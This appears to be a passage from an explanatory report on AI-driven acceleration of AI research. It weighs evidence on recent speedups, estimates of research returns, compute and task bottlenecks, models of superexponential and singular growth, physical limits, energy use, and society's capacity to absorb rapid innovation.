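| Points gained in | One-off jump | Higher steady rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Year 3 | 15 | 30 | 60 |

A company might get a jump in performance by training an unusually large model, and Mythos Preview could be such a case. Anthropic found that it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend of about 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a later model from the older Opus line, was only 1 point above the same trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new and larger class of model, and suggests that progress might fall back towards its old pace once computing power returns to trend.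 It also shows that estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on where the analyst divides the data. Moving the date of the break changed Anthropic's estimate from 1.86 to 4.28.

A single jump is unlikely to explain the whole change. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos, but that the later, unreleased models kept improving at the faster pace. METR also thought that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. There may have been both a jump and a lasting speedup. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. If so, the lasting increase in the growth rate is smaller than the 1.9 figure.

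AI research has had a lasting speedup of this size before, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

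Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist (2024), argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still active after METR's assessment, that Anthropic may simply have had the same acceleration as OpenAI, but later. The 2024 break came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once and then stayed fairly steady. If AI labour had added a second doubling, the pace of the leading models should have doubled twice, and it did not. The difference in timing could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 with all developers included, because some of them were already moving faster before October 2025.

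This is a strong objection to reading the AECI graph as evidence of AI speeding up AI. It weakens METR's view of the present less, because METR agreed that other factors mattered in late 2025 and based its judgement about AI's current role largely on evidence it could not publish. The objection and METR's view could both be right if reinforcement learning raised the pace at first and AI labour sustained it as those early gains ran out. AI's contribution would then have grown during 2026 while the overall pace stayed about the same.

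Some evidence suggests that the rate of progress is rising. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, though this measures activity rather than progress. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, but both estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's estimates also rose, from at least 1.5 in one set of model documentation to about 1.7 in another, and METR later estimated 1.9. Part of that increase may come from adding newer models to the same calculation, which would raise the estimate even if the pace had changed only once.

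The record since October 2025 is too short to show whether the rate of progress is higher but steady or still rising. Another year of scores would help, especially scores from unreleased models. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. A second year near 29 would indicate faster exponential progress, while a gain of 40 or more would be much better evidence that the rate was rising.

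## Are the returns to research high enough, and what could block the acceleration?

Whether AI software can keep speeding up its own progress on fixed hardware depends partly on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1, and partly on whether some part of research stays slow no matter how much AI labour a company has. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and researchers know even less about how tightly computing power for experiments limits progress.

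### Inferring r from past research

AI has never done all of its own research, so researchers infer r from years when people did the research. In Jones's model, the growth rate of technology settles at r times the growth rate of research effort, so they estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. An r of 2 means that efficiency doubles twice each time the total amount of research doubles.

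Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

Eth and Davidson relied mainly on work by Epoch AI. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms had become 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4.

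These figures depend heavily on how researchers measure efficiency. The estimate of 1.4 for r is based on efficiency doubling every nine months, but OpenAI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. With the same growth in research effort, that slower rate would lower r to about 0.8.

Eth and Davidson also thought that the estimates missed improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools around a model, and the appearance of abilities that earlier systems lacked. They judged that each of these might double r, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. The central estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* lie between 1 and 2.

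| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tadepalli, from Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several measures of AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |

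Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The other ranges are consistent with very different outcomes. In an example from Eth and Davidson, fully automated research first doubles software efficiency in a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Computing power grew in the same years

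In the software loop, computing power stays constant, but it grew enormously over the years these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have come from running more experiments. If labour and experimental computing have equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function and grew at the same pace in the past, doubling AI labour on fixed hardware would raise research effort by only 41%. The returns to labour alone would then be half the measured r, which for image recognition means 0.7 instead of 1.4.

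Many better algorithms also help only at large scale. Tadepalli cites work in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on scale. Counting only that part would make r about 0.1. Tadepalli also measures the fall in the computing needed to run a model of given ability, which on its own would make r about 1.4.

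A company that stopped adding chips would keep the algorithms that already work at its present scale, but it might struggle to find new ones if researchers have mostly been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may instead have looked for algorithms that suit larger scales because they expected more computing power. In that case, they might find plenty of other improvements once the hardware stopped growing.

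Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess for the returns to research from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. They based this change on judgement rather than measurement. The new range is centred on 1 in proportional terms, since it runs from half of 1 to double it.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and growth became superexponential in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are poor and come partly from different years. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Growth became superexponential in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. AI companies could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how quickly their models were becoming cheaper to run at a given level of ability.

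### How strong is the loop now?

These estimates of r apply to research that AI does alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to measure the loop while people still do much of the work. It represents the loop as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Multiplying these elasticities gives the loop's strength. As in the network of research sectors, a strength above 1 means that progress keeps accelerating, here without additional people or computing power.

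The main loop has three links:

1. **Research effort to efficiency.** The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, so this elasticity, which corresponds to r, is 1.
2. **Efficiency to capability.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. **Capability to research effort.** Almost no direct evidence exists on how much more research a company gets done when its models gain a point.

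The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points double research effort, which is a gain of about 15% per point. To see how close AI is to this threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half, and the loop's strength is about 0.56.

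A loop of 0.56 can't sustain an acceleration, but it can make progress much faster. Repeated rounds of feedback eventually increase a gain from another source, such as hiring, to 2.3 times its original size. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Also, if labour and experimental computing matter equally, as Cotra assumes, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and the gain is 4.4% per point. Even Cotra's tenfold speed-up of labour would be only about 15% per point if spread over the same 16 points.

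But an average over about 18 months could understate the loop's present strength. If the first eight points raised research effort by only 10%, and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. The paper concludes that the loop is still too weak but getting stronger. One sign is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But that growth also counts as research effort, so the first link is now weaker than 1 unless software progress has sped up to match.

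The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Drawing on the same model, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With the values above, this would mean that AI had raised research effort by only about 30% to 65% over those 16 points. His figure is low but not unreasonable, since the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of work from METR's May survey would make the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

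Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This all holds in Jones's model whenever β is above 0, including when r is above 1. These points rule out an explosion only if AI can't supply the extra research effort quickly enough. Naam saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in September. A month later, METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, but this doesn't contradict him, because the rate may stay at its new level. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI, and he expects very rapid progress in any case.

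### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, for example if AI could practise optimising code on its own computers but had too little data about other kinds of work. That would fall well short of the general second-order innovation Pueyo had in mind.

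Even a narrow acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient cuts the total by slightly less than half. Further improvements to it then save almost nothing until AI can help with the other process. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

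These limits are less serious if narrow progress spills over into other areas. An AI system that only optimised benchmarks might still discover, say, a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

### Bottleneck tasks

Research as a whole has the same problem as training a model. If AI could instantly do nine months' work of a ten-month project, but nothing could speed up or replace the remaining month, the project would go 10 times as fast at most. If AI did the nine months' work 100 times as fast instead of instantly, the project would still go 9.2 times as fast, so further improvements in AI would add very little.

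Usually something can replace part of the remaining work. People whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the rest, and a company may run thousands of cheap simulations in place of one expensive experiment. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. When σ is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads companies to use about 20% more computing per worker.

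If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is below 1, a fixed supply of one input caps total output, however much of the other is available. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no cap, and growth can be superexponential if the returns to research are high enough.

The table uses Tadepalli's formula to calculate the cap, which is the largest possible increase in research effort when AI labour is unlimited but the number of people is fixed.

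| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times | no limit |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | no limit |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times | no limit |

The tenfold limit in the ten-month example is the strictest case. Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI automation. At that value, people doing the last 10% of tasks would still limit research, but only after it had increased enormously.

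Automation can sustain growth without accelerating it, because the cap rises as AI takes over more tasks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, the cap rises by 4% a year indefinitely. Machines eventually do nearly everything, but growth stays steady because the few tasks left to people still limit output. Jones and Tonetti point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that the same work allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research.

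### How quickly will AI remove the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation from historical US economic data. They call the scarce tasks "weak links" because the weakest of them limits total output. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between then and 2023.

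In their model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but income doesn't become infinite until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

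These results depend on how fast automation proceeds, and the historical evidence for that is thin. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had become automated in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Bayesian Investor's critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The predictions differ mainly because the critique assumes automation will come sooner.

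Automation does seem to be moving much faster in AI research. Tadepalli estimated its pace from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. That improvement alone would cut the human share of the work by more than two thirds a year, and at that pace bottleneck tasks would not stop an explosion. Tadepalli's measure of whether capability is growing fast enough for an explosion is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

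That estimate assumes a model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. Research judgement doesn't fit this pattern. Comparing two research proposals takes a person far less time than Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon, yet the best model in *TASTE* agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance. If the last tasks left to humans are hard for reasons other than length, the human share could stop shrinking well before it reaches zero.

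### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI replaced every human researcher, it would still need computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what fixed hardware would then require:

- If σ between labour and experimental computing is above 1, growth is superexponential when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
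- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research, which is 2 if labour and computing matter equally.
- If σ is below 1, growth is superexponential only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find. A fixed human staff could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate was about 2.6. But the largest models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. When they counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, rather than its raw computing power, their estimate of σ was about 0.

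The first result implies that experiments impose no cap, while the second implies the strictest possible one. Neither is reliable. Both estimates use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Pricing computing differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line. The second estimate assumes that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. This assumption kept the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, so the researchers warned that the estimate could be badly wrong.

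The historical record is evidence against a low σ for raw computing power. Computing per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude since 2014. If computing and researchers were poor substitutes, extra computing should have become nearly worthless without more people to use it, yet companies still spend heavily on both. The argument is weaker for near-frontier experiments, because each one now uses so much more computing that the number of experiments has probably grown far less than computing has.

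A cap may also be too high to matter soon. In his post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, with labour and computing equally important today. Progress could not then accelerate forever, but an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software improve about 30 times as fast as it does today.

Eth and Davidson argued that AI researchers could also find ways around a shortage of computing. More efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. Researchers can learn from small experiments too. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. AI could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them once the result was clear, and concentrate on methods such as prompting that need little computing.

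Whitfill and Wu's second model partly addresses this. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading model, more efficient software doesn't increase their number, because it improves the leading model by just as much. A fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments would let a company run, say, 1,000 times as many useful experiments, but that number would then stay the same, so the bottleneck would remain. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating and learn from smaller and smaller experiments.

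Ho and Whitfill concluded that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that the best way to get better data is to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

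### Training time and physical experiments

Some steps take time however much labour and computing a company has. Training a leading model takes months, which limits how often a better model can take over the research. If training always took two months and each model were twice as efficient as the last, efficiency would grow 64-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. For growth to be faster than exponential, the improvement from each model to the next would have to get larger, or training would have to get shorter.

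Eth and Davidson expected training to get shorter. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Companies could also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, such as by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. They therefore thought training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

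Physical experiments are harder to shorten. A corn breeder with unlimited AI assistants still has to wait for the corn to grow. The assistants could choose better crosses and run more trials at once, but if that reduced the work from ten seasons to three, breeding would go only about three times as fast. To go much faster, the breeder would need a simulation good enough to replace most of the field trials, and building one might take years of field data.

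Physical testing will therefore slow innovation much more in some fields than in others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that any acceleration in the near term will be strongest where a computer can check the results, as in software and mathematics. Computational chemistry might produce new materials quickly, while progress could stay slow in fields where researchers have to test their ideas in the outside world.

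## Would superexponential growth run away or level off?

If r is above 1 and no bottleneck task slows progress, the equation for AI software reaches infinity on a definite date. Real growth must fall below the predicted curve before then, and how far and how fast AI progresses depends on where it does so. A limit on how quickly each round of improvement can happen would make the growth rate level off, while a limit on the technology itself would eventually stop growth.

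### Why use a model that reaches infinity?

Exponential growth can't last forever either. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and then their number levels off in an S-shaped curve. An exponential still describes the early part of that curve well. Ord argues that a hyperbola can be useful in the same way. It will probably stop fitting sooner, but growth is so steep near the end that even a brief fit may cover a very large rise in capability.

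World population is a real example. The formula of von Foerster and colleagues gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026, which has now passed. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the original paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years.

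In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used newer data and found that a hyperbola fits population from about 1700 to 2000, when it grew roughly tenfold. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve that would have become infinite in 3130. Extended to today, that curve gives about 0.8 billion people. The post-1700 hyperbola becomes infinite in 2030 and would put today's population above 60 billion. Each curve fits its own period fairly well but gives badly wrong predictions for the next.

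Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola's infinity with a rounded peak of about 8.2 billion people in 2030. The peak's date is weak evidence about the future, because his formula always puts the peak in the year when the hyperbola would have become infinite.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Superexponential growth can stay finite, as it does in Ord's equation dA/dt = A log A. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is also the rate at which log A increases. So log A increases at a rate equal to itself, which makes it grow exponentially, and A is the exponential of something that is already exponential:

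A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

This is doubly exponential growth. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date.

A simple test separates the two kinds of growth. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

A becomes infinite at time t* if the integral is finite, and never does if the integral is infinite. This test assumes that f(A) stays above zero, so that A keeps growing. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, so A becomes infinite in finite time. For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach a given level of A rises with log A, which has no upper limit. For f(A) = A log A, the time rises with log log A, which also has no upper limit, although it increases extremely slowly.

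The table shows how long a series of doublings takes under each equation when A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Number of doublings | Years if f(A) ∝ A | Years if f(A) ∝ A log A | Years if f(A) ∝ A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | just under 2 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 | just under 2 |

Ord says A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested the same form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

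Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way. Squaring the logarithm makes growth reach infinity in finite time, and a modest amount of duplication or depletion could make it slower than exponential. Ord would have treated the possibility as minor if he had not also considered how long each turn of the loop takes.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that AI puts every tiny improvement to use immediately, but a better training method doesn't help research until someone has trained a model with it. Ord calls the time for one full turn of the loop its "generation time", a term from population studies, where it means the average age of parents when their children are born. His examples range from seconds, for an AI agent rewriting the software around it, through months, for better pretraining, to decades, for replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

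If each loop of improvement takes a fixed time, growth cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each loop achieves. Suppose A starts at 2 and each loop adds A² to it. If improvement were continuous, A would become infinite after half a unit of time. If each loop takes one unit, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is roughly doubly exponential, but A stays finite because each loop adds a finite amount to a finite number. The same applies if loops get shorter but have a minimum length, because only finitely many can finish before any given date.

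Ord's theorem states exactly what singular growth requires when improvement comes in loops. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Growth is singular if and only if both of these are true:

- The generation times have a finite sum, so that infinitely many loops fit into a limited period.
- Capability rises above every finite level as the loops continue.

Generation times can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum, so the first condition is stricter than it may sound. Suppose the first loop takes 12 months, and the nth loop runs n times as fast. The loops take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the nth loop instead runs n² times as fast, the loops take 12, 3, 1.3 and 0.75 months, and so on, and infinitely many fit into less than 20 months. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with first working out this threshold.

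Success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. A loop that multiplies capability a millionfold every month never produces singular growth. But a loop that adds the same small amount each time will produce it if its generation times shrink fast enough. This is why Ord thinks doubling times can mislead. If each monthly loop gives a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time stays at a month and capability stays finite.

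### A loop that gets shorter

Suppose that, as in Solomonoff's example, each loop doubles capability and takes half as long as the one before, so the loops last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. If this continued forever, the loops would take 24 months in total. The table compares this case with one where no loop can take less than a month.

| Loop | Capability afterwards (start = 1) | Month it ends, no floor | Month it ends, one-month floor |
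|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 23.6 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 23.9998 | 35.5 |

Without a floor, capability in the model becomes infinite at month 24. With the floor, it is only 32 times its starting level by then and doubles every month afterwards. The two cases are identical for the first 22.5 months, so observations from that period could not show whether there is a floor.

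Growth under the floor is exponential but still very fast. Capability doubles in the first year and rises 4,096-fold in the third. With a three-month floor, it would reach only 16 times its starting level by month 24 and then rise 16-fold each year.

Some minimum time per loop seems almost certain. In the case without one, AI would have to design, build and test its successor in about 0.06 seconds by the 30th loop. Human populations also have a minimum doubling time. By late 2022, the formula of von Foerster and colleagues required the population to double in two years, which would have taken about four births in that time for every woman of childbearing age. Even if people had wanted large families, growth would have fallen below the formula's curve.

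The height of the floor is much less certain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that training a leading model takes about three months. Like Eth and Davidson, Ord thinks AI might shorten such steps substantially. But he expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because an agent can rewrite the software around a fixed model only so many times before the model itself limits further progress.

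### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines a floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability, and describes a plausible path in four phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability doubles at a steady pace.
2. **Superexponential transition.** AI does more and more of the research, so generation times fall and the growth rate climbs.
3. **Machine-speed exponential.** Loops can't get any shorter, and the growth rate settles at a much higher level.
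4. **Plateau.** Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows until it stops.

On this path, a superexponential model describes the second phase well but fails after it. The third phase depends on each loop multiplying capability by the same factor, as in the example above. Ord finds this plausible, but in the simple software model, when r is above 1, the percentage gain rises from one loop to the next, so growth stays superexponential, though not singular, even after loops stop getting shorter. The third phase would also not occur if capability reached its ceiling before generation times reached their floor.

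Early measurements can't show which path AI is on, because whether growth is singular depends on the whole course of the loop, and returns could strengthen or weaken later. Ord counts a measured loop strength above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic would fit the start of the second phase. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

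He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. Even if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### How far away are the ceilings?

Growth could stop at several levels. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. AI might stall well before reaching those limits. The best possible neural network may be much worse than some other kind of algorithm, and the best silicon chip may be much worse than physics allows. Training data could also limit AI, because much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on a particular setting, and so is missing from the data.

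In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimated the distance to some of these ceilings, measured in effective compute. They set aside human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of growth | Room for improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI software, including better training data | about 10 trillion times | 43 |
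| Energy efficiency of chips, current technology | about 200 times | 8 |
| Energy efficiency of chips, up to Landauer's limit | about 3 million times in all | 21–22 |
| Number of chips, using solar power on Earth | about 300,000 times | 18 |
| Number of chips, using all the sun's energy | a further billion times | 30 |

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. If each operation erases about ten bits, the maximum is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for chips now. This maximum is the best-supported figure in the table, although computers that avoid erasing information might exceed it.

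The energy figures combine two increases. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate, and that share might grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth might increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

The software estimate is much weaker. It starts from the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. GPT-6, then a future model, seemed likely to need about 10^29 operations for training, so matching the brain would cut the number of operations by a factor of 100,000. This assumes that an operation in a computer accomplishes about as much as one in a brain. Training could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. Davidson guessed that these factors added between 4 and 12 further powers of ten. The total is 9 to 17 powers of ten,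 and the table gives the midpoint.

In an online discussion of Forethought's work on software explosions, the paper's author called such estimates of the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that they deserved a much wider range.

This uncertainty about the ceiling affects the timing less than the generation time does. In the example with a one-month floor, capability would reach a ceiling of 10^9 times its starting level after about four years, and one of 10^17 after a little over six. With a three-month floor, reaching the midpoint of 10^13 would take nearly 12 years instead of just over five. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, it would take about 27 years.

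A 10-trillion-fold gain in effective compute is also less dramatic when measured by what AI can do. In recent years, each thousandfold increase has brought an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that pattern held, the whole software gain would amount to about four such advances, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

Growth may level off with little warning. In the standard S-shaped curve, the percentage growth rate is still seven eighths of its original value when capability reaches an eighth of its ceiling, only three doublings away. However, population growth slowed long before the Earth ran out of room, and AI progress could also slow for reasons other than physical limits.

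If software reached its ceiling, hardware could keep improving, but each round of improvement would take longer. Installing a new technology in chip factories and producing a large stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The slower loops may still be stronger. Leaving aside human obstacles, Davidson and colleagues put the probability that a fully automated loop could keep accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. So progress might level off for a time and then speed up again as robots built more factories.

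### Pueyo's floor after automation

In Pueyo's model, each product requires a minimum amount of energy, so efficiency also has a physical limit. Second-order innovation could help the economy reach that limit sooner, but could not remove it.

In his earlier example, physics allows energy per unit to fall by at most 80%, and output grows by 2.5% a year. If AI brought every product to its minimum energy use within ten years, output would by then be 28% higher and total energy use 74% lower. But with no further efficiency gains possible, energy use would then grow as fast as output. It would return to its original level 64.4 years from the start, the same point at which holding energy use constant became impossible in the original example. Reaching the minimum in five years, or in one, would save more energy in the meantime without changing that date.

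Faster growth in output would bring the date forward. If automation also produced the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu considered, with output rising by 30% a year, energy use would return to its original level after about six years, even if every product had needed only its minimum energy from the start. After ten years it would be nearly three times that level. Shifting to goods that need less energy could delay this, but Pueyo's model holds the mix of goods constant.

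The savings also depend on how buyers respond to lower prices. Pueyo wrote that superexponential innovation could keep energy use falling in a growing economy only if the economy avoided the rebound effect, in which cheaper production raises demand. Under the policy he imagined, prices are proportional to energy use, so cutting energy per unit by 80% also cuts the price by 80%. If each 1% cut in price raises sales by 0.5%, total energy use falls by 55% instead of 80%. If it raises sales by 1%, the saving disappears, and if it raises them by more, energy use goes up. Governments could prevent this by capping total energy use, and Pueyo noted that green growth proposals include instruments that could do so if applied thoroughly enough.

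Computing may be a case where demand grows faster than efficiency. Estimates of how far AI could progress include chips that are millions of times as efficient, but also a 300,000-fold increase in the energy AI chips use.

If output stopped growing and demand did not rebound, faster innovation would lower energy use in Pueyo's example towards 20% of its original level and keep it there.

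## Could people and institutions absorb innovation at that pace?

Cost models like Pueyo's treat innovation only as a source of efficiency. New technologies also create problems, which people have to notice, understand and agree how to handle. Pueyo argued that accelerating innovation would not leave enough time for this. Some writers think societies could cope if they prepared early, and others think new technology spreads too slowly to overwhelm them.

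### Problems that arrive faster than solutions

The argument about time comes from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows and colleagues used computer simulations to warn that continued growth would lead to social collapse during the 21st century. As Pueyo recounts, they also considered the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops to poorer countries. It improved people's lives in some regions and did social harm in others, which they attributed to differences in the institutions each region already had. They concluded that a society should prepare for a technology's side effects before introducing it on a large scale, and that this preparation takes a long time.

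Even ordinary exponential growth is hard to absorb. If the number of innovations rises as a power of cumulative production, as some patent data indicate, exponential growth in production makes the number of new innovations each year grow exponentially too. Suppose the number of new technologies that need rules grows by 5% a year. Doubling the number that institutions can handle then gains them about 14 years before they fall behind again. Under superexponential growth, each further doubling gains them less time than the one before.

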